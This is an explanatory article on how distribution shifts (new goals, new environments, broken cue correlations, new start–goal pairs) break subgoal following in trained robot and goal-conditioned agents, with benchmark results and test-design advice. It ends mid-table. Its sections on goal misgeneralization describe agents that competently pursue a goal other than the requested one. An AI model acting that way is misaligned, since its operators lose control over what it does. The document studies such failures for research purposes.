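# Kinds of distribution shift that break subgoal following in trained agents

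## What does it mean for a trained agent to follow a subgoal?

In machine learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Many agents now take the task as an input, so one robot controller can fetch a cup or close a drawer depending on the request. A person or another program can then guide the agent through a long job by requesting intermediate goals, called *subgoals*, one after another.

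This kind of steering usually works under the conditions in which the agent trained, but it may fail elsewhere. A *distribution shift* occurs when people use an agent in situations that differ from those in its training. The agent may still go where its operator sends it after such a shift, or it may move skilfully towards something nobody requested. The result depends largely on whether the shift changes the goal, the environment, the cues that accompanied the goal in training, or the pairing of start and goal.

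### States, actions and goals

A robot arm stands at a kitchen counter with a carrot and a pot in front of it. The *state*, s, is the whole situation at one moment, here the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the carrot and the pot. An *action*, a, is a small command such as "move the gripper two centimetres left" or "close the fingers". A *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, and π(a | s) is the probability that it picks a in state s. A *goal-conditioned policy*, π(a | s, g), also takes a goal, g, as input.

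A goal can specify all of the world's state or only part of it. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) treats each goal as a yes-or-no test on states, f_g(s), which equals 1 when the state satisfies the goal. For a simulated arm that pushes a box, the goal is satisfied when the box lies within a fixed tolerance of its target, wherever the arm ends up. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of maze, manipulation and drawing tasks, uses a stricter definition in which each goal is a complete state, and the policy should reach any state from any other in as few steps as possible.

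The task "put the carrot in the pot" breaks down into the subgoals of reaching for the carrot, gripping it, lifting it over the pot and letting go. In a hierarchical system, a high-level policy takes the task and the scene as input and outputs the next subgoal. A low-level, goal-conditioned policy then selects the actions. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained low-level robot policies on an unusually wide range of subgoal commands: subtasks, bare motions ("move left"), points in the camera image, and traces for the gripper to follow. They considered the labels in ordinary robot datasets too coarse for fine control, so they used other models to expand about 38,000 task labels into nearly two million commands.

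Subgoals can come from a human operator or a model. Chen and colleagues tested both a planner they had fine-tuned for the job, which issued a new command every five steps, and an off-the-shelf model. The robot system in *τ0-VLA* (2026) has its own high-level policy that generates subtasks, while the planner in *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) can be a local model or a frontier model reached over an API. Experiments can also use an oracle planner, which always supplies an optimal subgoal. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) used one in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* to separate the quality of the policy from the difficulty of the task. With a real planner, failures are harder to explain, since either bad subgoals or a policy that ignores good ones could cause them.

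### How such a policy learns

The most direct training signal is a reward for reaching the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues give the agent −1 at every step on which the goal test fails and 0 otherwise. An agent that never reaches the goal by luck receives only −1, so its rewards don't distinguish better actions from worse ones. They illustrated this with a toy problem in which each action flips one bit in a string of n bits and the goal is to match a random target string. A standard algorithm solved it only up to n = 13.

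Their remedy was *hindsight relabelling*. After an episode that aimed at g and ended somewhere else, the algorithm stores the episode a second time as if the end state had been the goal. The relabelled episode counts as a success, and it is valid because the goal affects the agent's choices but not how the environment responds to them. With relabelling, the same algorithm solved strings of up to 50 bits. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) points out that relabelling requires a way to tell which goal a given state achieves.

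Relabelling also permits training with no rewards at all. *Behavioural cloning* trains a policy to copy the actions in recorded trajectories. In the goal-conditioned version that Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, describe, the algorithm picks a trajectory, picks a step in it with state s and action a, and takes as g some state that occurred later in the same trajectory. It then adjusts the policy to make the recorded action more probable:

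max over π of E[ log π(a | s, g) ], with the triplets (s, a, g) drawn from the dataset.

What does the ideal solution to this objective look like? Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, worked it out with Bayes' rule:

π(a | s, g) ∝ p(g | s, a) · β(a | s).

Here β(a | s) is the average behaviour in the data at state s, whatever its collectors were trying to do, and p(g | s, a) is the discounted probability of reaching g at some later time after taking a. The policy reweights β by each action's probability of reaching g. If every recorded action in s makes g about equally likely, the policy stays close to β. The reweighting also doesn't guarantee good performance. In a toy problem with two tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues found that the cloned policies received about 13% less reward than the policies that had produced the data. More data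 would not help, because the shortfall comes from averaging over the two tasks.

Zhou and colleagues measure how much the goal contributes using the conditional mutual information I(A; G | S), which is how much knowing the goal helps predict the action once the state is known. Suppose a robot has to move three objects. Up to six orders lead to the same final arrangement, so knowing the arrangement does little to help predict which object to pick up first. A policy that takes a goal as input can still learn to barely use it.

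*Temporal-difference learning* takes another route, through values. Q(s, a, g) estimates the discounted future reward of taking action a in state s when the goal is g. For each recorded step from s to a next state s′, the algorithm moves Q(s, a, g) towards

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′, g),

where r is the reward for the step and γ, a number just below 1, discounts the future. The policy then favours actions with high values. Since the estimate at s′ may rest on a different trajectory that also passed through s′, value can flow back from a goal to states that no single trajectory connects with it. This is one meaning of *stitching*.

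The methods therefore differ in which (state, goal) pairs enter training.

| Method | State | Goals that accompany it in training |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with rewards and hindsight relabelling | a state the agent visited | the goal requested in that episode; goals achieved in that episode |
| Behavioural cloning with hindsight relabelling | a recorded state | states that occurred later in the same trajectory |
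| Temporal-difference learning on recorded data | a recorded state | that state itself; later states of its trajectory; random states from the whole dataset |

The mixture in the last row is common practice. Both *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) and *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sample goals this way. A random goal adds a new state-goal pair to training but doesn't show which action is right, because no recorded action was an attempt at that goal. The agent has to infer the right action from the value estimates.

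### Robots that take written instructions

Much current work on general-purpose robots uses *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The instruction serves as g. Developers start from a vision-language model already trained on large amounts of images and text, then fine-tune it on robot demonstrations, typically by behavioural cloning. According to the survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), this approach is attractive because the policy can use broad knowledge of objects, relations and instructions to predict actions. Well-known examples are RT-2, OpenVLA, and two models named π0 and π0.5. In the basic recipe, developers pair each image from a demonstration with that demonstration's instruction.

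Many of these models are fine-tuned and tested on LIBERO, a simulated tabletop benchmark that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, originally built to study lifelong learning. It has 130 tasks, each with a written instruction and 50 demonstrations by human experts who operated the robot remotely. The simulator decides success by checking conditions such as In(A, B), "object A is in B". VLA results usually cover four groups of ten tasks:

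- LIBERO-Spatial: put a bowl on a plate, choosing between two identical bowls by their location.
- LIBERO-Object: pick up and place a different object in each task.
- LIBERO-Goal: the objects and their layout stay the same, and only the requested outcome changes.
- LIBERO-Long: longer tasks with several steps.

### Control as a counterfactual claim

*Subgoal control* means that if we changed only the subgoal and kept the scene fixed, the agent would bring about the newly requested outcome instead.

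Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*. They call a policy consistent if, from every state, it reaches each goal g at least as well when commanded to reach g as when commanded to reach any other goal. Their *goal sensitivity* is the policy's average performance at reaching a goal when given the right command, minus its average performance when given a randomly chosen one. It is zero for a policy that ignores its goal input.

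One way to test whether an agent follows a subgoal is to change the goal information and leave everything else the same. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such a test on simulated robots in a U-shaped maze, using policies that receive a learned direction towards the goal. Across three trained policies, 42 start–goal pairs and four initial headings, the robots succeeded 45.8% of the time with the correct direction and 0.2% of the time with the direction reversed. In a puck-pushing task, the same reversal cut success from 35.9% to 2.9%, although the arm still made frequent contact with the puck. These results show that the policies use the direction. They don't show whether a reversed direction would have taken the robot to the place it pointed to, which is necessary for the direction to fully control the robot.

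A high success rate on the training tasks doesn't always show that an agent follows its subgoals, because some tasks can be solved without using them. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe a setting where success is enough evidence. They prove that in a world with N states, where goals are drawn uniformly from all states and the agent must be at the goal at an exact time, average success equals goal sensitivity plus 1/N. The 1/N is the success rate of a policy that ignores the goal, since a random goal matches the agent's location with probability 1/N. The equation can fail under other conditions. If the agent only has to pass through the goal before a deadline, a policy that visits every state in time will always succeed, whatever the goal is. And if each scene always comes with the same goal, the agent can learn what to do from the scene and ignore the request.

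Robot benchmarks often have this last feature. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) tests three VLAs on LIBERO with and without the instruction. The success rate without the instruction is a *no-goal baseline*.

| Model | With instruction, average | Without instruction, average | Without instruction, LIBERO-Goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
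| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |

π0.5 could thus have achieved more than half of its successes from the camera images alone. LIBERO-Goal is the exception. Its ten tasks share a scene, so a policy that always carried out the same task would score 10%, and two of the models scored almost exactly that without the instruction. With the instruction, all three scored above 95%, which is good evidence that it controls what they do for those ten trained requests, but no evidence about requests outside training. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) makes a related criticism of the whole benchmark, that its test tasks are nearly identical to its training tasks.

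A low score on the no-goal baseline is ambiguous. The model may have needed the instruction's content, or it may have done badly because a missing instruction is unfamiliar input. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), π0 averaged 26.25% when a generic command such as "do something" replaced every instruction, somewhat more than with no text in the experiment by Fang and colleagues. A high score is also ambiguous, because a model might rely on the scene only when it has no instruction. To resolve the ambiguity, a tester has to give the robot a different feasible instruction in the same scene.

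### Two ways to fail

Suppose the robot has learned to put the carrot in the pot, and someone now asks it to put the mushroom on the plate. It might stop short and close its gripper on air, or it might pick up the carrot and place it neatly in the pot. Both trials count as failures, so we can't distinguish them by success rate.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) made the distinction precise. In a *capability failure*, the agent no longer does anything sensible. Their presentation slides give the example of a video-game agent that fails when the contrast of its screen image changes. In *goal misgeneralization*, the agent keeps its skills but uses them for something other than the intended goal. Formally, they ask whether the agent's trajectory is better explained by a policy pursuing some reward or by an arbitrary, unoptimised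 policy. If the first explanation fits better and the agent gets low reward in the new setting, they call it goal misgeneralization. They consider this potentially more dangerous than a capability failure, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can reach far worse states than one that is stuck.

Their definition concerns agents with a single fixed objective. For a goal-conditioned policy, the intended objective changes with every request, and the practical test is whether the behaviour fits some other goal better than the requested one. Fang and colleagues apply a simple version of this test to robots. They score each trial against both the new instruction ("faithful") and the task the robot originally learned in that scene ("biased"). This method finds only the wrong goals that a tester thought to look for. A robot that competently pursued a third goal would score zero on both and look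 like one that had broken down.

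## What are the four kinds of shift, and how can a test isolate each?

Four features of an episode matter for distribution shift: the environment e, which covers the layout, appearance and physics of the place; the start s; the requested goal g; and a *cue* c, some feature of the scene or the instruction that predicts the goal. Training draws them together from a joint distribution p(e, s, g, c). Later use draws them from a different one, q(e, s, g, c). The *support* of a distribution is the set of values with non-zero probability, so p(g) = 0 means that nobody ever requested g in training. The four kinds of shift are then:

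- *New goal*: someone requests a g with p(g) = 0, in an environment with p(e) > 0.
- *New environment*: someone requests a g with p(g) > 0, in an environment with p(e) = 0.
- *Broken correlation*: for a cue value c that occurs in both training and use, q(g | c) differs from p(g | c).
- *New start–goal pair*: p(s) > 0 and p(g) > 0, but p(s, g) = 0.

A new goal or a new environment brings in something that training never contained. The other two rearrange familiar things.

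### The usual formal frame

Researchers usually describe such problems with a *contextual Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a distribution of initial states. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, added a context x and a function M that maps each context to its own decision process:

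M(x) = (S, A, pˣ, rˣ, π₀ˣ).

All contexts share the states S and actions A, but the transitions, rewards and initial states may vary. The motivating case was a website whose visitors behave differently depending on age, location or device, and the learner had to infer the context from their behaviour.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a broader version in which the agent may observe some or all of the context. The context stays fixed during an episode but can change between episodes. For a self-driving car, the destination is a visible part of the context and sets the reward, the weather affects what the car's sensors register, and the road surface affects how the car moves. In the notation above, x = (e, s, g, c). A generalisation test uses one set of contexts for training and another for testing.

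The frame places no limit on how the training and test contexts relate. As the survey points out, it is easy to construct a problem in which the training contexts are no help with the test contexts. Predicting whether an agent will cope therefore requires a further assumption about what the two sets share, which differs across the four kinds of shift.

### A robot in six rooms

Picture a delivery robot in a house with six rooms along one corridor: kitchen, study, bedroom, lounge, nursery and bathroom. Its training consists of four trips, all equally common:

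- kitchen to bedroom
- kitchen to lounge
- study to lounge
- study to nursery

On every trip, a lamp is on in the goal room, and the robot can see its light from the corridor. The robot often drives past the bathroom, but nobody sends it there. By the end of training, it completes all four trips every time.

The table applies one shift at a time. For simplicity, the start and the goal are just the names of rooms.

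| Test | Trip | Lamp | House | Start | Goal | Start–goal pair | Lamp marks the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training trip | kitchen to lounge | lounge | familiar | familiar | familiar | familiar | yes |
| New goal | kitchen to bathroom | bathroom | familiar | familiar | new | new | yes |
| New environment | kitchen to lounge, in another house | lounge | new | familiar | familiar | familiar | yes |
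| Broken correlation | kitchen to lounge | bedroom | familiar | familiar | familiar | familiar | no |
| New start–goal pair | study to bedroom | bedroom | familiar | familiar | familiar | new | yes |

A new goal always creates a new start–goal pair, because no start was paired with that goal in training. The term "new start–goal pair" refers only to cases where the start and the goal each appeared in training, but never together.

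Whether a goal counts as new also depends on how the robot receives it. If the operator types the word "bathroom", the word is outside the training support. If the operator instead gives a position in metres along the corridor, and the bathroom lies between the bedroom and the lounge, the same request falls between two trained values. According to the survey, values between trained ones on an ordered scale should be easiest to handle, followed by new combinations of unordered values, values beyond the trained range of an ordered scale, and entirely new unordered values. Standard reinforcement learning probably cannot handle the last two, the survey suggests, without prior knowledge from elsewhere. A robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model has such knowledge, so the ordering may not hold for it.

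### Familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations

Suppose a monitor keeps separate lists of the houses, starts, goals and lamp positions seen in training, and flags any item that is not on its list. It would flag the second house and the request for the bathroom, but it would miss the trip to the lounge with the lamp in the bedroom and the trip from the study to the bedroom, because every item in those two tests is on its list.

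Even this tiny example leaves most combinations untested. Two starts, three goals and three lamp positions make 18 combinations, and training covered four.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) classifies shifts by the component of the interaction that changes. In one example, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, but someone has mirrored the camera. The image still shows "left" 70% of the time, so a monitor that tracks only the images detects no change, although every image now shows the opposite of the agent's true side.

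The survey calls one form of this *combinatorial interpolation*. In its example, an agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and vice versa. A test with both at 0.5 combines two familiar values that never occurred together in training. Ghugare and colleagues apply the idea to states and goals. They use *stitching* to mean generalising to (state, goal) pairs whose state and goal each appeared in training, but never together. In the house, the robot has left the study on some trips and entered the bedroom on others, but no trip went from one to the other, although the corridor connects them.

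A broken correlation needs a separate measure, because no new value has to appear at all. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, studied image classifiers and separated *diversity shift*, where some feature values occur in only one of the two datasets, from *correlation shift*, where the values are shared but go with different labels. For a feature z that does not determine the label y, their measure of correlation shift is, in the discrete case,

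D_cor = ½ · Σ_z √(p(z) · q(z)) · Σ_y | p(y | z) − q(y | z) |,

with the first sum over values of z that occur in both datasets. It runs from 0 to 1.

Let z be the lamp's position and y the requested room. If the lamp now always lights a wrong room but lights each room as often as before, D_cor is 1 and the diversity shift is 0. If the lamp's position is instead independent of the request, with the same frequencies, D_cor is 0.625 because the lamp is still sometimes right by chance. Ye and colleagues found that most algorithms designed to cope with distribution shift beat ordinary training on at most one of the two kinds. An algorithm's success on unfamiliar values is therefore poor evidence that it can handle broken correlations.

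The cue can mislead the agent even if it is not perfectly reliable in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a shift in terms of a true goal and a *proxy goal*, such as "go to the lit room". A training level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some proxy-optimal policy falls short of the best achievable return by more than a constant C. The shift raises the share of distinguishing levels from α in training to β in use.

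With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy loses at most α in training, because it can go wrong only on distinguishing levels. In use, it can lose more than βC. If the lamp was in the wrong room on 1% of training trips, following it lowered the robot's average return by at most one percentage point. A training run that stops within a point of the optimum may well leave the robot following the lamp. The proof shows that this can happen, but experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

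### One test can mix several kinds

The table's new-goal test can't distinguish a robot that understands the new request from one that only follows light, because the lamp is on in the bathroom, where the robot is supposed to go. Leaving the lamp in the lounge would combine a new goal with a broken correlation, so a failure could come from either. No lamp position isolates the new goal for a robot that trained with the lamp always in the goal room. To isolate it, the tester needs a robot trained on data where the lamp's position carries no information about the goal.

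Robot experiments have the same problem when a whole scene serves as the cue. If a particular arrangement of bowls and plates always came with one instruction in training, giving any other instruction in that arrangement breaks the correlation between scene and goal. If the robot also never trained on that instruction, the test includes a new goal too. The tests by Fang and colleagues combine both shifts because they give new instructions in trained scenes.

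A tester can separate the effect of a broken correlation from that of a new goal by comparing an instruction that training paired with a different scene and one that never occurred in training. If the robot fails on both, the broken correlation is enough to explain the failure. If it succeeds on the first and fails on the second, the new goal is the more likely cause, as long as the two tasks are about equally hard.

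New start–goal pairs also overlap with broken correlations. In the house, nobody who started the robot in the study ever requested the bedroom, so the start was a partial cue to the goal. The robot can safely learn to ignore the lamp, which has no bearing on the right route, but it can't ignore its starting position, because the route always depends on it.

### Changes that call for a different action

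A second distinction cuts across the four kinds. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) call a change *nuisance* if the required action stays the same, as when an instruction is reworded, and *counterfactual* if the required action changes, as when the instruction requests a different object. "Action" here means task-level behaviour, such as which object to pick up and where to put it, so small differences in movement don't count.

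New environments and broken correlations can take either form.

| Shift | Nuisance version | Counterfactual version |
|---|---|---|
| New environment | The owner repaints the walls | The lounge and the bedroom trade places |
| Broken correlation | The request stays "lounge", but the lamp moves to the bedroom | The lamp stays in the lounge, but the request changes to "bedroom" |

The two versions of the broken correlation expose different faults. A robot that follows the lamp fails both. A robot that has memorised "from the kitchen, drive to the lounge" fails the counterfactual version but passes the nuisance one, because its old behaviour is still correct when walls are repainted and lamps are moved. It can therefore score highly on the nuisance version even if the subgoal has no effect on what it does.

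Only counterfactual tests can establish subgoal control. Nuisance tests help determine whether that control survives a change that should be irrelevant. A score averaged over both can look acceptable even when performance on the counterfactual tests collapses, as happened with the policies that Chen, Hou and colleagues tested on LIBERO-PRO.

### Is the test what it claims to be?

A tester first has to check that the supposedly new item is absent from training. This is easy to get wrong. In D4RL, a widely used collection of recorded trajectories, some supposedly new start–goal pairs turned out to be in the training data. Hindsight relabelling makes the check harder because it turns states that the agent passed through into training goals, so a list of the goals that people requested leaves some training goals out.

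Some benchmarks make the check difficult. In Procgen, a set of arcade-style games, a random seed determines each level, and agents typically train on 200 seeds and are then tested on the full range. The survey notes that it is hard to verify that a level from a new seed contains a new combination of elements. It recommends environments in which the experimenter sets the relevant factors directly.

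*MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) follows this approach with simulated robot arms, holding out one factor per test suite. In the first suite, the target objects lie on one half of the table during training and on the other half during testing. The other three suites use unseen examples of familiar objects, new categories of object, and new combinations of familiar subtasks, respectively. In the first two suites, each test task has a trained counterpart, so a drop in success can't simply reflect harder tasks.

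Such a check covers only the data that the experimenters control. When a policy is built on a pretrained vision-language model, an object described as new may be new only to the robot data. For example, the model may have processed thousands of pictures of pineapples even if the policy never handled one in robot training.

The test must also deliver the changed instruction to the policy. Chen, Hou and colleagues found that the released LIBERO-PRO code took the instruction from a file's name, while the changed instruction was inside the file, so the policy received the old instruction and the simulator scored it on the new task. After correcting this, they wrote a scripted controller that read the target object from the delivered instruction and used the objects' true positions. It completed 90 of 100 trials in a set of changed-object tasks where π0.5 succeeded 11% of the time. The script's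 success rules out missing instructions and impossible tasks as explanations for π0.5's low success rate.

### How well can a policy do without the goal?

The usual summary of a generalisation test is the *generalisation gap*, the average return on the training contexts minus the average return on the test contexts. But according to the survey, a policy that acts at random in both has a gap of zero. So can a policy that ignores its goal in both, and its success rate, which the no-goal baseline measures, may be high.

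Suppose a scene comes with k equally likely goals and each needs a different outcome, so one trial can satisfy at most one of them. A policy that ignores the goal behaves the same way whichever goal the operator requests. Let uᵢ be the probability that its trial ends in outcome i. Its success rate is

(1/k) · u₁ + (1/k) · u₂ + … + (1/k) · u_k = (u₁ + … + u_k) / k ≤ 1/k,

because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. With ten goals the ceiling is 10%, and with two it is 50%. With k = 1 it is 100%, and the test says nothing about whether the policy used its goal. If the goals are not equally likely, the ceiling is the probability of the commonest one.

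The number k is how many goals remain possible given what the policy can observe. When the delivery robot starts in the kitchen with all lamps off, two trained goals remain possible, so a policy that doesn't see the request can succeed at most half the time. Switching the lamp on reduces k to 1. For a benchmark with several scenes, the highest success rate such a policy can reach is the average of 1/k over the scenes. If half the scenes allow one goal and half allow four, a policy that ignores every request can reach 62.5%.

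Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, came close to this bound in practice. They trained a small robot policy with and without instructions. Without instructions, success fell from 95.8% to 9.2% on LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share a scene, and by at most 11.2 points on the other three LIBERO groups. On RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks in which the scene identifies the task, the policy without instructions did slightly better, at 78.5% against 75.8%.

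Training a second policy without instructions avoids the ambiguity in the baseline by Fang and colleagues, where the missing instruction was itself unfamiliar input. But this measures how far the benchmark can be solved without language, and it can't show whether the original policy takes the shortcut. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy trained without instructions scored 44.6% on 24 simulated household tasks, while one trained with them scored 47.8%. Because the scores are so close, the 47.8% is hardly any evidence that the policy trained with instructions follows them, though it may.

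A test can also keep the instruction but remove its usable content. *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies* (2026) does this with instructions in Greek, after confirming that an otherwise identical policy with no Greek demonstrations scores at chance on them. The paper also describes earlier cases of the same problem, in which models did well on questions about images without access to the images, and instruction-following navigation models matched full systems while using only one of the inputs.

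The baseline has to run on both the training tasks and the shifted test, because a shift can change k. For instance, the test scenes may contain fewer objects, only one of which can be picked up.

### What did the robot do instead?

Once the ceiling is known, a tester still has to find out what the agent did in the failed trials. A trial has three main outcomes: the agent follows the request, repeats some trained behaviour, or does nothing coherent. The second corresponds to goal misgeneralization and the third to capability failure, provided that the trained behaviour differs from the requested one.

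Chen, Hou and colleagues labelled 381 trials of π0.5 by hand as the original task, another trained task, a hybrid of familiar pieces, correct or nearly correct behaviour, or collapse. A second person independently labelled 117 of the trials. Their agreement on the main question, whether the robot had fallen back on familiar behaviour, was κ = 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement was only 0.61 for the finest set of seven labels, so the broad categories are more trustworthy.

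By this count, 69% of the 381 trials showed familiar behaviour and 4% showed collapse. But the trials included two types of change under which the familiar behaviour could still be right, such as moving the target by 10 cm. Without those, familiar behaviour rose to 87% of 291 trials. The same policy therefore looks considerably better or worse depending on how many of the changes call for a new action.

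Simulators can score trials automatically. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports 21,350 LIBERO trials, each checked against the success conditions of every task, not just the requested one. These checks showed that some apparent successes came from a policy that carried out one default task, such as turning on the stove, and succeeded only when that was the request. Checking every task's conditions also catches wrong goals that a comparison with a single trained task would miss.

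Wilcox and colleagues turn the idea into a score. In every MESA scene, the objects allow several tasks of kinds that occurred in training. If S is the rate at which the robot completes the requested task and D the rate at which it completes another feasible one, their *language following rate* is

L = S / (S + D).

It estimates how often the robot did the right task, given that it completed one at all.

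On trained tasks with new surrounding objects, π0.5 had S = 62.8% and L = 87.6%. On tasks with new categories of object, it had S = 26.4% and L = 44.1%. Solving for D gives wrong-task rates of roughly 9% and 33%. The share of trials in which the robot completed nothing rises from about 28% to 40%. The increase in wrong-task trials therefore accounts for about two thirds of the drop in success. The comparison is rough because the two suites contain different tasks.

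L doesn't distinguish between a robot that reaches for the right object and drops it and one that reaches for the wrong object and drops it, because both count as having completed nothing. An L of 90% based on a handful of completed trials is weak evidence of control, so S and D should appear alongside it.

### How many trials are enough?

Real-robot tests often involve ten or twenty trials per condition, and a score of zero can look more decisive than it is. If the true success rate is r and trials are independent, the probability of 20 failures in a row is (1 − r)²⁰. The largest r that still gives this result at least a 5% chance solves

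(1 − r)²⁰ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

Zero successes in 20 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%, as a one-sided 95% bound. With 10 trials the bound is 26%, and with 200 it is 1.5%. In a physical test by Chen, Hou and colleagues with an unseen object in an unseen position, a conventionally trained policy succeeded in 0 of 10 trials. This doesn't show that the policy never succeeds, but it is clearly worse than the 8 out of 10 that a differently trained policy achieved.

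Small samples also make it hard to distinguish weak control from none. When ten goals share a scene, a policy that ignores the request but always completes some task has a success rate of 10%. In a test of 20 trials, it would succeed 3 or more times about a third of the time, so a 15% success rate is no reason to think that the request affects the policy's behavior.

The calculation assumes independent trials, but repeated attempts at one task by one trained policy are only approximately independent. Fifty more trials of the same task would reduce the uncertainty about that task, but they wouldn't show how the policy would do on a different new goal or whether a second training run would produce the same behaviour.

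## Can an agent reach a goal it was never trained on in an environment it knows?

An agent can often reach a new goal if it lies among the goals it was trained on. Suppose the delivery robot receives its goals as positions along the corridor and has trained on many positions between 4 and 10 metres. It only has to *interpolate* to reach 8.3 metres for the first time, but it has to *extrapolate* to reach 13 metres. A request to fetch the newspaper is an unseen type of goal because it isn't a position along the corridor.

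Training determines a network's behaviour only for the goals used in training. The rules "drive to g" and "drive to g, but never past 10 metres" would both complete every training trip. They also agree at 8.3 metres, where a network whose output changes smoothly is unlikely to go far wrong because there are training goals close by on either side. If the goal is at 13 metres, the first rule reaches it but the second stops at 10. Since both rules fit the training trips equally well, the outcome depends on the network's design and the learning method. Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023) warn in *Learning to Extrapolate* that a standard deep network can perform arbitrarily badly on goals outside the trained region unless its designers build in more knowledge of the problem.

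### One value function for all goals

An early statement of the hope that agents could go beyond their trained goals came from Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*. Value functions usually estimated future reward for a single goal. Schaul and colleagues proposed one network for all goals, including new ones. One part of it turns the state into a short vector φ(s), another turns the goal into a vector ψ(g), and their product estimates the value:

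V(s, g) = φ(s) · ψ(g).

"Universal Value Function Approximators" trains a two-part network from a table of known values, with a row for each state and a column for each goal. The method first finds a short vector for each state and each goal so that the products of these vectors reproduce the table. It then trains one part of the network to output the state vectors and the other to output the goal vectors, ψ(g). A new goal has no column in the table, but the network can still compute ψ(g) for it.

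In a small grid world with deadly lava squares, an agent trained on a random half of all goals learned values that were still useful for the other half. Most of the held-out goals had training goals as neighbours, so this tested interpolation. A test of extrapolation used a grid of four rooms, with training goals in three rooms and test goals in the fourth. The policy scored 24% (± 8%) there, on a scale where random movement scores 0% and optimal behaviour scores 100%.

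That result is weak, even though the conditions were favourable. The network was trained on correct values rather than having to learn them from rewards. It had also been trained on the squares of the fourth room as states, though never as goals, and its two parts could share what they learned about a square. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto, Schaul and colleagues, 2019) later described this kind of generalisation as relying on the network's ability to interpolate.

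### How the goal is written down

Whether two goals are neighbours depends on how they are encoded. In their simplest experiments, Schaul and colleagues gave every goal its own on-off input. This encoding let them fill in missing pairings of familiar states and familiar goals, but a new goal would switch on an input whose weights had never been trained. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, they instead encoded each goal as the screen coordinates of a pellet to eat. A network trained on 29 pellets then approximated the values for five others well.

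Coordinates help because places with similar coordinates are usually near each other, although a wall can separate them. Raw sensor readings are less reliable. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) tested a robot whose goals were laser range readings taken at the target position. Two distant places can give similar readings, so the difference between readings was a poor guide to the distance left to travel.

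When a goal is given in words, the agent must rely on similarities the text encoder learned in earlier training. The encoder may represent "mug" and "cup" similarly, but the robot policy must also have learned to use that similarity. Whether it has is uncertain even for large pretrained models that accept new written instructions in trained scenes.

### Unseen goals in offline training

Many robot policies learn offline, from a fixed set of recordings with no further practice. *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is the founding study of unseen goals in this setting. It compares two main families of methods. *Pessimistic value learning* lowers the value estimates of actions that the recordings don't contain, because those estimates are often too high. *Weighted imitation* copies recorded actions, giving more weight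 to those with a high *advantage*, meaning they brought the agent closer to the goal than its usual behaviour would.

The first test used a point moving on a plane. The recorded trajectories and goals lay mainly on the upper half of a circle with radius 10. The test goals lay all around that circle and another of radius 20. The correct rule was simply to move in the direction g − s, by at most one unit per step in each dimension.

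Plain behavioural cloning generalised well from clean expert recordings but copied the noise in noisy ones. A value-based method without pessimism overestimated the value of unrecorded actions and produced odd paths. The pessimistic method stayed in the upper half when it had clean expert data, and generalised fairly well only with large, broad datasets. Weighted imitation did well throughout.

Yang and colleagues then built a benchmark of nine task groups in which a simulated arm or hand reaches for positions or moves an object. Each training dataset covered only part of the goal space, such as the right half of the table, the near part or the low part. Nine tasks use goals from the trained region, and 17 place the goal, the object's starting position, or both outside it. They tested each policy on 200 random goals per task and repeated the training with five random seeds.

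The 17 shifted tasks therefore mix new goals with new starts. In nine of them, one per group, only the goal is outside the trained region. The middle column below shows the average for those nine.

| Method | Type | Trained goals | New goals, familiar starts | All 17 shifted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT(τ) | weighted imitation | 91.2% | 68.3% | 70.9% |
| WGCSL | weighted imitation | 88.1% | 62.1% | 62.1% |
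| GoFAR | weighted imitation | 83.3% | 39.3% | 40.5% |
| CQL+HER | pessimistic values | 68.7% | 48.0% | 46.5% |
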